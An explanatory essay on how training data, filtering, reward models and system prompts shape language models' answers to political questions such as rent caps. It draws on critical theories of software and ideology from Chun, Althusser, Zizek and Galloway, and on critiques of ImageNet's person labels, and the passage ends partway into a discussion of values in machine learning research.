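# How trained models carry the political assumptions of their data and design

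## What it means for a model's answers to carry political assumptions

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers. People ask political questions of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models. The answers depend on the texts the developers gathered, the answers they rewarded during training, and the instructions they added later. Critics of software have argued since the early 2000s that people learn political assumptions from programs and interfaces, both through routine use and through defaults, which are what a system does when the user chooses nothing. Those critics mostly had in mind programs that somebody wrote line by line. Nobody writes a language model's answers that way, so it is not obvious where a political assumption could get in, or what it would mean to say that one had.

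Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should rents be capped?" Tenants, landlords, economists and political parties disagree about this, and the person hasn't indicated which side they are on. The chatbot's developers have already made many decisions that affect the reply, most of them without housing in mind.

### One question on its way through training

Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built a family of models. It started with about 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, up to the end of 2024. Web pages supplied about three quarters of the final training text, and academic documents supplied most of the rest. An economist's paper on rent control therefore has a good chance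 of being included, while what tenants say to each other at a meeting can be included only if somebody writes it up online.

The team then curated the texts by choosing, filtering and weighting them. It removed spam and adult sites with a blocklist, dropped pages that were too short, too long or too full of symbols, and kept only documents containing English, which left 38.8 billion. The language rule may matter most for the rent question. Berlin capped its rents in 2020, and Germany's constitutional court struck the cap down the following year. Nearly everything Berliners wrote about it is in German, so a model trained on the remaining pages learns about the cap from what English-speaking journalists and economists wrote. The team also removed duplicates, which cut the collection to 9.7 billion documents. As a result, a news agency's story on rent control counts about the same whether one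 newspaper ran it or three hundred did.

The team next sorted the pages into 24 topics, including "Politics", and gave each page a quality score. They had trained the scoring program to distinguish good text from ordinary web text, using as good examples answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, along with several collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Such a program would probably score a clear, patient explanation of housing supply above a tenants' union leaflet, even if nobody at the institute had any view about rents. The team repeated the best pages up to seven times in the training text and, in the example they give, discarded the bottom 40 percent. To set the share of each topic, they trained many small models on different mixtures and looked for the mixture that did best on a set of test tasks, including coding and mathematics. The share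 of science and software rose steeply, and the same calculation determined the share of political writing.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict its training text. For Olmo 3, this stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than really answering questions. Given "Should rents be capped?", it might continue as a web page would, with the opening of an opinion column, a second exam question, or an angry comment. It has no single answer, since many continuations are possible, and the likelihood of each depends on what followed similar words in the training text. If "rent control" usually appeared near "shortage", a continuation about shortages becomes likely.

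Ettinger and colleagues ended the base model's training on more selective material, which included instructions with example answers. The distinction between a base model and a chat model (the same model after later training stages) is therefore less clear than the names suggest, which makes it harder to find the source of a political slant by comparing the two.

Those later stages are called post-training. Developers train the model on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the Olmo 3 recipe and counted 2.1 million example answers, some 300,000 of them from a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. Whoever writes or selects the examples must decide what a good reply to a contested question looks like. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four options. Given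 a question about rent caps, a developer could train the model to refuse, or to avoid the point, for example by reporting which cities have caps. The model could also be trained to set out every reasonable view, which requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, or to take a side with a label disclosing that it has done so.

After the model has learned from examples, people or other models compare its answers, and training shifts it towards the preferred ones. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company has since early 2024 rewarded answers that fit a set of written character traits. One of these is that nobody should be able to tell from an answer whether the model is conservative or liberal. Under that rule, a reply saying flatly that rent caps reduce the supply of housing would tend to lose to one that attributes the claim to economists and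 adds tenants' advocates' response. But the scoring may itself lean politically. Developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to grade answers, and *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that publicly available reward models gave left-leaning statements higher average scores than matched right-leaning ones. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in the values that reward models favour to the base models they were built from. The web text used to train a base model can therefore also influence the ratings, even where they seem to reflect only human judgement.

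The finished chat model then receives a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) advises caution about giving personal opinions on contested political topics and permits the model to decline a yes-or-no format. A user who adds "answer yes or no" to the rent question may still get a few paragraphs. A tenant who asks for a speech in favour of a cap should get the speech, with the opposing case at the end. These instructions cover the company's own website and apps. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that they do not apply to businesses that reach the model through its programming interface, so a landlords' association could run the same model under quite different instructions.

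Finally, users can alter a model's reply through their wording, memory of earlier chats, a chosen style and web search. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that the company's models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. A model may therefore answer "Why do we let landlords bleed tenants dry?" differently from "Should rents be capped?" The length of the conversation may also matter. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) examines how a model's positions change as text builds up in a conversation, and includes rent control among its topics. OpenAI says in *Intellectual freedom by design* that its settings for tone and instructions do not change the facts. Even so, they could change the politics of an answer, since OpenAI itself counts one-sided framing and selective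 evidence as bias even when each fact is correct.

### Two senses of "ideology"

Most people use "ideology" to mean a set of political beliefs, such as liberalism or conservatism. In this everyday sense, a chatbot leans left if it regularly favours rent caps and right if it regularly opposes them. A consistent tendency to support or oppose a policy, party or government is a political stance, and researchers can measure it by counting the answers that show it.

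Critical theorists, in a tradition that goes back to Marx and Engels, use "ideology" to mean ideas and practices that make a particular social order seem natural to the people who live in it. For example, a model might reply that supporters of rent caps think they protect tenants from sudden increases, while opponents think they discourage building. This is about as neutral as a short answer can be in the everyday sense, but it may be thoroughly ideological in the critical sense, because both sides take for granted that homes are things owners let for profit and that the most a government can do is adjust the price. The reply never mentions public ownership, and nothing in it prompts the reader to notice the omission. The media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun has argued that software in general works as ideology in roughly this sense.

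A model could therefore pass every test of balance between parties and still make political assumptions seem natural, which is the critical theorist's complaint. Conversely, a chatbot that openly supported one party would be ideological in the everyday sense, but it would hardly make its position seem natural, because everyone could see that it was taking a side.

### Three claims that people run together

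Writers who say that models "carry" political assumptions may be making any of three claims. The causal claim is that data and design change a model's political answers. The critical claim is that the model makes one social order seem natural. The evaluative claim is that this is a fault. Each can be true without the others, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

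The causal claim is the easiest to test. Researchers can change the filter or the example answers, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the model answers questions about rent differently. If it does, the claim holds for that change, but the result doesn't yet establish anything about naturalness or blame. Someone can accept the causal claim and still hold the neutrality thesis, the view that technologies have no values of their own and that only their makers and users do.

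The critical claim is harder to test because comparing models can't reveal an assumption they all share. If every developer's model treats housing as a commodity, the comparison will show no difference between them, and the claim predicts that they will all leave this assumption unstated. But a claim that counts both slanted and balanced answers as confirmation is not worth much, so critics have to say what kind of answer would count against it.

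The evaluative claim needs a standard, and the obvious candidate is neutrality. Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible, because moderate views are political positions too and taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. A model that refuses to answer a question about rents, for example, arguably helps whoever benefits from the present law. They also doubt that neutrality is always desirable, because people may want a model that expresses opinions, and because reliable information may not be spread evenly across the political spectrum, so that strict balance would mean including worse sources. Still, they see value in neutrality because it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds and because reasonable people disagree. They conclude that neutrality comes in degrees and that developers should approximate it.

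If the impossibility argument is right, it weakens the simplest form of the evaluative claim, because it makes little sense to blame a developer merely for failing to do what nobody can do. The fault would have to be more specific, such as a slant that the developer could have avoided or that it concealed. Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", so critics and companies can measure against different standards and both claim to be right.

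### Bias from data, design and use

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by the information scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, sorts bias by where it originates, which helps to locate a model's political assumptions. Preexisting bias comes from attitudes that people or institutions held before the system existed, as when a client writes racial prejudice into the specifications for loan-approval software. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machinery or from the way designers turn a messy problem into a procedure. One of the paper's examples is a program that decides the order in which planes take off by listing the airlines alphabetically, which consistently favors airlines early in the alphabet. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, often because the users differ from those the designers imagined, as when schools give mathematics software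 designed as a competitive game to pupils whose culture values cooperation.

For language models, the three kinds of bias correspond roughly to data, design and use. Attitudes to landlords found in the web text are preexisting bias. A quality score that ranks explainers above leaflets is technical bias, since it turns "good writing" into a number. Emergent bias would arise if people in Vienna, where the city is the largest landlord, asked about rents using a model that its developer had balanced between the two American parties. This is plausible, since Anthropic says that its test of even-handedness dealt mainly with American politics. The match is imperfect because the people who rate answers bring preexisting attitudes into the design stage.

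Friedman and Nissenbaum also count systematic discrimination as bias only if it is *unfair*, so calling something biased in their sense means calling it unfair. Their account of where bias comes from is useful without that judgment. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020) applies this line of work to machine learning and concludes that people have a duty to address the social origins of bias as well as the software. That seems right at least for preexisting bias, since a better filter would not change the underlying attitudes.

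### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Close readings of software and of model answers bear mainly on the critical claim. A reader can identify assumptions in an answer that a left-right score does not capture, but cannot show by reading alone which stage of training introduced them.

Studies of training data only partly address the causal claim. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between the political stances in training texts and those of the models, already present in most base models. This correlation could have other causes, which training experiments can better rule out because they compare models before and after a change. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that geopolitical bias, such as taking sides over a military action, enters in post-training.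 The two results suggest different sources of bias, but slant between left and right need not have the same source as slant between countries.

In an audit, researchers systematically test a finished system by giving it questions or tasks and scoring its answers. An audit can show that a slant exists, which any claim about its cause presupposes, without showing where it came from. The results depend heavily on how a stance is defined. *IssueBench* (2025) asked models in neutral terms to write about 212 issues and found a clear default stance on at least 70 percent of them. A stance counted as clear if at least half the responses shared it, even if it was neutral. GPT-4o-mini had a clear stance on 180 issues but was consistently for or against on only 111.

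Experiments on users matter more to the critical claim than their authors usually acknowledge. Inspecting a model cannot establish whether an arrangement *seems natural*, because that is a fact about people. Such experiments can also extend the causal claim from a model's answers to its users' opinions.

Written rules show what developers intended, and public incidents show what happened when things went wrong. Both can support the causal claim only if interpreted carefully, because training can teach behaviour that conflicts with a company's written rules, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges. They are more useful for the evaluative claim, because critics can hold the developer to a published standard. Experiments cannot settle whether that standard is good, which is a matter for political argument.

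## Close readings of software and interfaces as ideology

Most programs never mention politics, so the claim that software makes a social order seem natural needs an explanation. Wendy Chun offered one in *On Software, or the Persistence of Visual Knowledge* (winter 2004–05), and other critics have argued over it since. She called software "a functional analog to ideology", meaning roughly that it does the same job as ideology. She did a close reading of the words, pictures and settings that people meet on a computer, and of the history of programming, asking what each encourages people to take for granted.

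### How programming languages hide the machine

Chun begins with the programmers. The ENIAC, an American computer of 1946, had no software in today's sense, and its operators rewired it for each new problem. In 1947 its staff converted it so that they could set switches instead. Two years later programmers in Cambridge, England, had their computer, the EDSAC, translate codes such as "A100" ("add the contents of location 100") into numbers it could run. With languages such as FORTRAN, a scientist could write something close to a formula, leave another program to work out the steps, and, in theory, run the same text on different machines.

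This was convenient, but each improvement let programmers forget more about the machine, and also about people. Chun argues that commands to computers descend from commands to women. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, a male analyst would call out changes to a program and a member of the women's naval service would make them. When the American computer pioneer Howard Aiken asked the mathematician Grace Hopper for a set of coefficients by Thursday, she answered, "Yes, Sir." Programming languages kept the form of these orders but hid the people who had carried them out.

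Later reformers deliberately hid details from programmers. Edsger Dijkstra campaigned against the "go to" statement, which makes a program jump to another point in its code, because these jumps kept readers from matching the program's text to what the machine was doing. John Guttag, who worked on ways for programmers to ignore the details of one another's code, held that "Knowing too much is no better, and often worse, than knowing too little." Chun concludes that programmers gained a feeling of mastery while losing power over the machine.

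The fact that software hides the machine is weak evidence of ideology on its own, because most skilled work depends on ignoring some details. McKenzie Wark, discussing Chun's work in Public Seminar in 2015, observes that a car mechanic can replace a gasket without knowing the metallurgy of the engine block. Chun therefore also needs to show that software shapes how people see their own position, and she takes this idea from the French philosopher Louis Althusser.

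### The desktop as an imaginary relation

Althusser (1970) held that ideology represents people's imaginary relation to their real conditions of existence. Culture on the Edge's *Mystifying and Making Farmers* explains that by "imaginary" he meant something closer to the way people imagine themselves into those conditions, not a false picture of them. An employee may know the exact wage and hours of a job and still think of it as a free bargain between equals. Althusser also rejected the old theory that priests and despots had invented beautiful lies to keep everyone obedient. On his account, nobody has to plan the effect. This matters for software because most interface designers presumably just wanted to make computers easier to use.

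Chun calls the computer desktop, with its folders and recycling bin, an imaginary relationship to the hardware, which is really transistors switching on and off. If she is using Althusser's idea strictly, the role this picture gives the user matters far more than the absence of real folders in the machine. It casts the user as someone at a private desk, with papers to file and the right to throw them away. Chun adds that the choices an operating system offers also limit what its users can imagine doing.

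Chun's reading fits Althusser's theory less closely than it seems to. By "real conditions" Althusser meant above all the relations of production, that is, who owns, who works and who takes the proceeds. Chun puts hardware in their place. But transistors are neither employers nor owners, and it is hard to see whose position the desktop protects by hiding them. To make the reading political, a critic has to show that the desktop also gives users a mistaken idea of their relationship with somebody who has interests, such as the company that sold them the system.

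### "Preferences" and "my documents"

Chun comes closest to showing this when she reads the wording of menus and folders. A manufacturer chooses a program's default settings and puts them in a menu labelled "Preferences", so even someone who has never opened the menu has a full set of preferences that somebody else chose. Chun says that users don't notice this steering unless a default frustrates them or they work with more than one system. If she is right, people who use both Mac and Windows computers should be more aware of defaults than people who know only one of them, which researchers could test.

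Her reading of folder names relies on interpellation, Althusser's word for how an address such as "you" invites people to see themselves as a certain kind of subject. In his example, someone in the street, perhaps a policeman, shouts "Hey, you there!" A passer-by recognises that the call is for him, turns round, and in turning becomes a subject. Althusser said he told this as a sequence only for convenience, because people are always already subjects and there is no moment before the call.

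Chun finds a similar call in the folder name "my documents". The words "my" and "you" refer to whoever is speaking or listening, so a company can address millions of people with one word and each of them can take it personally. Here, she says, "my" emphasizes that the computer belongs to the user. Chun argues that user accounts had earlier encouraged a similar sense of ownership on systems such as UNIX, where many people shared one large machine but logged in separately. Advertisements add a character for the user to identify with. Apple invited its customers to "think different" alongside Martin Luther King and Albert Einstein, and Linux offered its users a well-fed penguin as a mascot.

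### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Chun accepts that everyone knows there is no little bin inside the computer. She draws on the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek to argue that an interface still works as ideology when its users are not fooled by it.

Žižek, in *The Sublime Object of Ideology* (1989), starts from Marx's phrase "they do not know it, but they are doing it" and argues that the illusion lies in the doing rather than the knowing. People know that a banknote only entitles them to a share of what other people make, but when they buy and sell, they treat it as if it were wealth itself. Žižek calls them "fetishists in practice, not in theory", a fetish being an object that people treat as having powers which really come from elsewhere. Teaching them economics would not change their behavior, because they never held the mistaken belief. Žižek also differs from Althusser on this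 point. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Slavoj Žižek*, he thinks that a successful ideology lets people keep a conscious distance from its ideals and doesn't need to brainwash them. Someone who jokes about being spied on while clicking "Accept" would be an example.

Chun's argument depends on Althusser's earlier claim that ideology exists in practices and rituals more than in ideas. He liked Pascal's advice to doubters, which was roughly to kneel, move their lips in prayer, and wait for belief to follow. But Althusser called his thesis "unproven" and asked readers to be well disposed towards it "in the name of materialism", and Chun doesn't prove it either.

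The comparison between folders and money is also doubtful. Treating money as wealth keeps a market economy going, while treating an icon as a folder keeps a naming convention going, and as Wark's essay points out, a paper file is already a metaphor. It is not clear that users know better, either. In a 2010 discussion with Chun, published in Electronic Book Review, Jeff Nyhoff, who had a background in theatre and computer science, maintained that most people truly believe they are moving the objects on the screen directly. Chun agreed that the relation between full belief and acting as if one believed was a great question. Answering it requires knowing what users think, but neither of them cited any evidence from users.

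### Where Chun stops the comparison

Chun herself warns against taking the parallel between software and ideology too far, because "reducing ideology to software empties ideology of its critique of power". Theories of ideology are supposed to explain why people put up with their rulers and employers, and a theory about icons and circuits can't do that unless it also covers who gains from them.

Software can also expose what ideology hides. Chun discusses They Rule, a website where visitors could map the connections between the board members of the most powerful corporations. A Marxist critic would do much the same with pencil and paper, so here software is a tool for criticising ideology, and the comparison between software and ideology breaks down. In an endnote, she suggests that the parallel may even reflect badly on theories of ideology. Interfaces may fit these theories so neatly because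 both treat human behaviour as a kind of theatre.

The remaining claim is that software resembles ideology in form, showing some things and hiding others. Critics must establish separately whose power a particular program serves. Chun wants people to stop treating the ordinary idea of software as common sense, but she says explicitly that she isn't condemning software, whose pleasures she enjoys.

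### Habit as "ideology as action"

Chun's later work restores some of the missing politics. *Habitual New Media, or Updating to Remain (Close to) the Same* (Chun, 2016), the introduction to her book *Updating to Remain the Same*, shifts attention from what people see on a screen to what they do there without thinking. She proposes that "our media matter most when they seem not to matter at all". Search engines, for example, are no longer exciting, but they have become the default way of finding information.

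She takes the mechanism from the psychologist Wendy Wood. People first do something deliberately to reach a goal. After enough repetition, cues in their surroundings trigger the action without a decision, and the habit can persist after the goal is gone. A person might turn on phone notifications while waiting to hear about a job, get the job, and still reach for the phone at every buzz five years later. Habits are also more specific than goals. Someone who wants to lose weight can do so in many ways, but the habit of eating potato chips in front of the television is satisfied only by eating them.

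Chun's argument becomes political when she turns to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whose term "habitus" refers to the acquired dispositions that lead members of a class to act alike without following a rule or agreeing to do so. Bourdieu drew on the American psychologist William James, who called habit the "enormous fly-wheel of society", after the heavy wheel that keeps an engine turning steadily. James thought that habit keeps the miner in the mine and protects the rich from the envy of the poor. On this view, the miner doesn't need to believe the arrangement is fair, or have any opinion about it, as long as he keeps going to work. This is why Chun describes habit as "ideology as action" and contrasts it with false consciousness. Habit is a better foundation for the argument than the desktop, because James's example includes a social order and people who benefit from it.

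Technology companies need customers to form habits, but a customer who is content with an old phone won't buy a new one. Chun sums up their solution in the slogan "Habit + Crisis = Update". If people hear that a familiar program has a security flaw, they install the update, accept whatever else the company has put in it, and return to their old routine. In that sense, Chun remarks, hackers are the software companies' best friends. Chun thinks that crises prevent real change when they become ordinary, because people spend their energy on staying where they were, whereas the economist Milton Friedman believed that only a crisis produces real change.

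Chun also thinks that habit is changing. For the nineteenth-century French philosopher Félix Ravaisson, a person who practises kindness eventually becomes kind without effort and needs no prompting or reward. In the popular account by the journalist Charles Duhigg, a cue sets off a craving for a reward, and the craving keeps the habit going. Chun thinks Duhigg is describing addiction, and she finds this revealing because constant updating leaves people dependent on the next thing, whereas older habits would have left them satisfied.

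Chun also discusses the word "you", *Time* magazine's Person of the Year in 2006. She notes that it is both singular and plural, but that even in the plural it reaches people one by one. Newspaper readers could picture a nation of others reading the same paper that morning, whereas network users, in her view, get an endless series of messages addressed to each of them alone. She connects this with neoliberalism, by which she means a system that treats all human dealings as market transactions between individuals. She suggests that people who act all day as separate users find it harder to think of themselves as "we".

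Chun's suggestion may be true of some people, but habit stabilizes whatever people repeat, including washing their hands and going to union meetings. William James called habit the fly-wheel of society, and that description would apply equally to a socialist country. A habit is ideological only if it keeps a particular social arrangement in place. Chun makes that connection by interpreting slogans and magazine covers, and she does not track how users' sense of "we" changes.

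### Galloway's reply: software as a model of ideology

The media theorist Alexander Galloway responded to Chun's first essay in 2006 and later revised his response as a chapter of *The Interface Effect* (Galloway, 2012). He agrees that software and ideology are alike, but he finds the likeness in how programmers build programs. He says software is less a vehicle for ideology than a simulation of it. A propaganda film is a vehicle because it carries a message that a critic can extract and argue with. A simulation reproduces how something works, whatever message it carries, if any.

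Galloway argues that software, like ideology, declares and conceals at the same time. Programmers have to declare everything, because a computer rejects any expression that the rules of the language do not cover, while human listeners cope quite well with new slang. Yet programmers also hide most of what they have declared. In Java, they mark each part of a program as public, protected or private, and other parts can send a value to a public routine and receive the result without access to how the routine produced it. They have sound practical reasons for this, since hiding details lets several people work at once and gives each of them less to keep in mind, according to a textbook Galloway quotes. Users see the same pattern on the screen, where the browser displays a page's layout instead of the code that describes it, and the numbers in an image file appear as colours.

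Galloway compares the way software hides its workings with the way Marx's commodity hides the labour that went into it. One part of a program might come from a desk in Redmond and another from a desk in Bangalore, without the user knowing. Galloway says he is pointing out a similarity of form, not alleging a conspiracy. But similarities of form are easy to find. A sealed envelope also shows an address and hides a letter, and that doesn't make it a model of capitalism. The example of Redmond and Bangalore is persuasive because readers know something about wages in the two places, which they didn't learn from the structure of the code.

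Galloway's point about open source is stronger. He argues that open source conceals too, although many programmers hope that publishing a program's source code, the text that programmers write, will make the program less mysterious. The code still disappears from view whenever the program runs. He is right about the experience of using a program, but publication matters in other ways, since a stranger who reads the code may discover that the program sends out data about its users, and can warn them.

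Galloway also claims that "code is the only language that is executable". A registrar who says "I pronounce you husband and wife" changes something only because other people accept the words, whereas code changes the state of a machine whether or not anyone accepts it. This is a large difference for critics of ideology. A government or company that wants people to stop copying music may fail to persuade them that copying is theft, but it no longer has to persuade them if it can get the right code onto their computers. Galloway concludes that software turns ideological force into data structures and logic, and so affects people in ways that ideology never did.

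A more basic objection to Galloway's method is that he assumes his conclusion. He says that he isn't trying to unmask the politics of this or that program, and that software "asks a question to which the political interpretation is the only coherent answer". For him, interpreting a technical object at all means interpreting it politically, so no reading could find that a program has no political meaning worth mentioning. This may be a reasonable way to choose a subject, but it can't count as a discovery about software.

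### Source code and what it causes

In *On "Sourcery," or Code as Fetish*, Chun (2008) objects to the claim that code simply executes. Source code can't run until another program, usually a compiler, translates it into instructions for a particular processor. Galloway had treated source code and its translation as equivalent, like an equation before and after someone multiplies both sides by the same number. Chun responds with the example of adding 1 and 2, which takes five instructions on one family of processors: put 1 in one register (a small store inside the processor), put 2 in another, add them, copy the result to memory, and end the routine. None of those steps appears in the sum, and somebody had to decide on them.

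A 2010 discussion in Electronic Book Review describes a short C++ program that someone posted online in 1987. The program tested whether −1 was greater than 2 and explicitly specified a comparison that respects minus signs. Because of an error, the compiler treated −1 as a large positive number, so the result was yes, the opposite of what anyone who had read only the source code would have expected.

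Chun says that source code becomes a source only "after the fact", once compilers, chips and people have made it run. She calls it a kind of fetishism to treat code as the sole cause of what a system does, because this credits the text with powers that come from all of these together. Reading the code does not cure the fetishism, she adds, because fetishists already know what they are doing. She makes a similar point about users, drawing on the writer Matthew Fuller's observation that the model of a function always differs from what happens when people use it, and that the more features Microsoft added to Word, the more ways its users had to go astray. Chun says this gap complicates any claim that software determines how people behave. It also complicates some of her own readings, including the claim in her first essay that software disciplines its users.

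Wark points out that code, unlike a magic charm, really does control things. Chun herself says that source code can do things, so her claim must be that it never does them alone. That is true, but it is also true of most causes. In the 2010 discussion, Jeremy Douglass asked whether every attempt to say what causes what, including a controlled experiment, would count as a fetish, and worried that people would use the word to dismiss all partial knowledge. Chun replied that calling something a fetish is not simply to dismiss it. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how to tell a fetish from an ordinary, incomplete explanation. The more useful lesson is that a critic who finds a suspicious line of code, or a suspicious menu, has found one of the conditions of an effect and must still look for the others.

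### One default setting, read both ways

An example from Chun's first essay can be used to try out both authors' ideas. In the early 2000s, Microsoft's Media Player sent Microsoft information about a CD when someone played it, and sent CNN a "unique identifier" when someone played certain CNN video clips. Users could prevent both by making two changes to the default settings. By installing the player, they also agreed to automatic security updates that might stop them from copying or playing protected music. According to Chun, Microsoft advertised the player as something like a better boom box.

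The boom box is the imaginary relation. Listeners picture themselves alone with a machine and a disc they own, but they are also dealing with a company that has reserved the right to change the machine. The reporting continues unless they act, and the program counts their inaction as a preference. Žižek's point also applies, because listeners may have read about the reporting in a newspaper and still press Play. The later argument about habit applies too, since they might have stopped to look through the settings the first time, but by the hundredth CD the question no longer comes up. When a security scare arrives, they install an update that is supposed to make the computer safe, though Chun comments that "secure" here means secure from the user.

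Galloway doesn't discuss the player, but it suits his argument. Microsoft disclosed what it was doing, in the licence and in the settings, while the program hid each transmission behind a Play button. Publishing the source code wouldn't have changed what the listener saw. Most importantly, the restriction on copying works by executing code, so even a listener with excellent arguments that copying music is perfectly moral ends up with a file that won't copy. This part of the reading depends little on Althusser, because the listener doesn't have to imagine anything for the restriction to work.

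Chun's warning about source code applies even here. The update can restrict the listener only if it reaches the computer, the restriction works as intended, and the listener keeps using this player. An engineer could also defend an innocent reading, in which the player had to identify the disc to display its track titles, which most people like to see. The facts about the settings fit this reading and Chun's equally well.

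### What close reading can and cannot establish

Some of a close reader's claims about a program can be checked. Anyone with an old copy of the Media Player could see whether the reporting was on by default and how many changes it took to turn it off. From such facts a reader can infer a possible meaning and a possible mechanism, such as a default that becomes a habit. Close reading is useful because it raises questions that nobody would otherwise think to test, such as whether "Preferences" is a misleading label.

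Close reading can't establish that an interface changes its users. In Windows Vista, released in 2007, Microsoft renamed the "My Documents" folder "Documents". If the old name had been calling people to see themselves as owners, the change should have weakened the call a little. It may have done so, or millions of people may have failed to notice, and we can't learn which by studying the two labels. Althusser writes that a shout in the street reaches the right person "nine times out of ten", but he didn't base that figure on a count. Langdon Winner's case of bridges too low for buses raises a similar problem, since we can't tell from a bridge's height who stayed at home because of it.

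Even a pattern among users would leave the cause uncertain, as Chun's discussion of a famous obesity study illustrates. The study found that the risk of obesity was about 45 percent higher among people directly connected to an obese person than it would have been in a random network, and concluded that obesity spreads through social ties. Chun reports the reply of Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas, who showed that it is mathematically difficult to distinguish such spreading from the tendency of similar people to behave alike. Her remarks about Apple face the same difficulty, because if Mac users did think of themselves as creative individualists, the advertisements might have led them to think so, or people who already thought so might have bought Macs.

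Careful readers can also disagree about which social order software reflects. In her 2011 book *Programmed Visions*, Chun linked software to a neoliberal logic. Wark, whose essay covers much of the same history, doubts that software encodes such a logic and suggests that "neoliberalism" may be an inaccurate name for an economy organised around software. More close reading is unlikely to settle this, because both readings draw on the same documents.

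Users' own accounts of whether they are affected are hard to interpret under this theory. Althusser says that people inside an ideology believe themselves to be outside it, so a user who denies being affected fits the theory. If Žižek is right, a user who admits it with a shrug fits the theory too, and any answer can then be taken as confirmation.

The claim that ideology lies in what people do is more promising, because researchers can observe it. They could randomly assign listeners to use the same player with the reporting switched on or off, and count how many in each group ever change the setting. Some months later, they could offer both groups an unrelated program that asks for similar information. If the people who had lived with reporting agreed more often, the default would have changed what they found normal. Otherwise, this default at least would have affected only what Microsoft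 knew about them.

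## Close readings of trained models

Chun could interpret a folder name because someone at a company had chosen it. People choose much less of what is in a model that learns from examples. Critics who wanted to read such a model therefore started with the parts people still made by hand, the training data and its labels.

### The labels in ImageNet

Researchers at Princeton and Stanford developed ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in 2009, and many others have used it to train programs that recognise objects. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen examined the categories it uses for people. In *Excavating AI*, they describe a smiling woman in a bikini labelled "slattern" and a young man drinking beer labelled "alcoholic".

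The label "alcoholic" supports Crawford and Paglen's argument better than "slattern", which is a plain insult that anyone could delete. Calling a man in a photograph an alcoholic implies that alcoholics are a kind of person and that a camera can recognise one. A program trained on the label picks up both assumptions, though nobody stated either. They therefore doubt that deleting offensive words would solve the problem, because the practice of sorting people by their looks would remain.

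Paglen trained a model on only ImageNet's person categories to show what the labels could do. He wrote in *ImageNet Roulette* that the project let the training set "speak for itself". The ImageNet team then announced that it would remove half of the 1.5 million images of people. In a statement printed by The Art Newspaper (2019), Paglen and Crawford welcomed this as a first step.

However, most models described as trained on ImageNet were never trained on the label "alcoholic", which leaves a gap in the evidence. Researchers who said they had used ImageNet usually meant a smaller version with 1,000 categories, and Wired (2019) reported that only three of those were for people: scuba diver, groom and baseball player. ImageNet Roulette shows what a model learns from labels like "alcoholic" if someone trains it on them, as Paglen did. He also told Wired that the data had apparently gone unexamined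 for ten years, a complaint about researchers' habits that the evidence supports better.

In language model training, the closest equivalents to ImageNet's labels, such as "slattern" and "groom," are the 24 topics and the quality score that the Olmo 3 team used to sort web pages, and the guidelines that companies give to the people who rate answers. A critic could read these as Crawford and Paglen read ImageNet, since people created them.

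### Correlation and a selected past

In her later work *Discriminating Data* (Chun, 2021), Chun criticises correlation, the tendency of two things to occur together, which is most of what a learning program looks for. Her criticism therefore applies even where there are no labels to read.

According to Penguin's description of the book, developers trained predictive policing systems on studies of mostly underserved neighbourhoods. Suppose such a program finds that past arrests cluster in one district and predicts more crime there. The police send more patrols, the patrols make more arrests, and the new arrests go into the data for the next version. The prediction comes true partly because people acted on it. Chun's overview, quoted in LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2021), describes this as an attempt to "close off the future by operationalizing probabilities". Testing adds to the problem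 because developers usually score a model on how well it predicts old data held back from training, so a model that correctly expected a break with the past would score poorly.

Her second example is homophily, the principle that similar people tend to form ties. According to Penguin's description, the concept comes from research on white Americans' attitudes to living in public housing that was biracial yet segregated. Later researchers treated it as a general law of networks, and engineers built systems that group people with others like them. If Chun is right, a pattern that housing policy did much to create came to look like a fact about human preferences. This is ideology in the critical sense, and the example is more specific than her claim about the desktop because she identifies the arrangement that came to seem natural.

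Other parts of the argument are weaker. Chun connects correlation with eugenics, and Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistic, were eugenicists. But epidemiologists also used correlations to link smoking to lung cancer, so the method's origin doesn't determine its politics. The feedback loop also requires someone to act on the prediction. If a city responded to a forecast of arrests by opening a youth centre, the centre could help make the forecast wrong by preventing some of those arrests.

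A language model would create this feedback loop through the text people write with it. People use a model trained on old articles about rent control to write new ones, and developers collect those to train the next model. Whether this narrows the range of opinion depends on how much of the new text people take from models unchanged, and on how far post-training moves the models' answers away from the views in the old articles.

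### A count of what researchers value

Critics usually choose their own examples, which makes it hard to know how typical the examples are. Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. Annotators read every sentence of each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 in all, and marked each value the writers invoked in favour of their own work. They started with a list of values and extended it as they read. They also recorded whether the writers connected their project to a social need, whether they discussed possible harm, and who employed and funded them.

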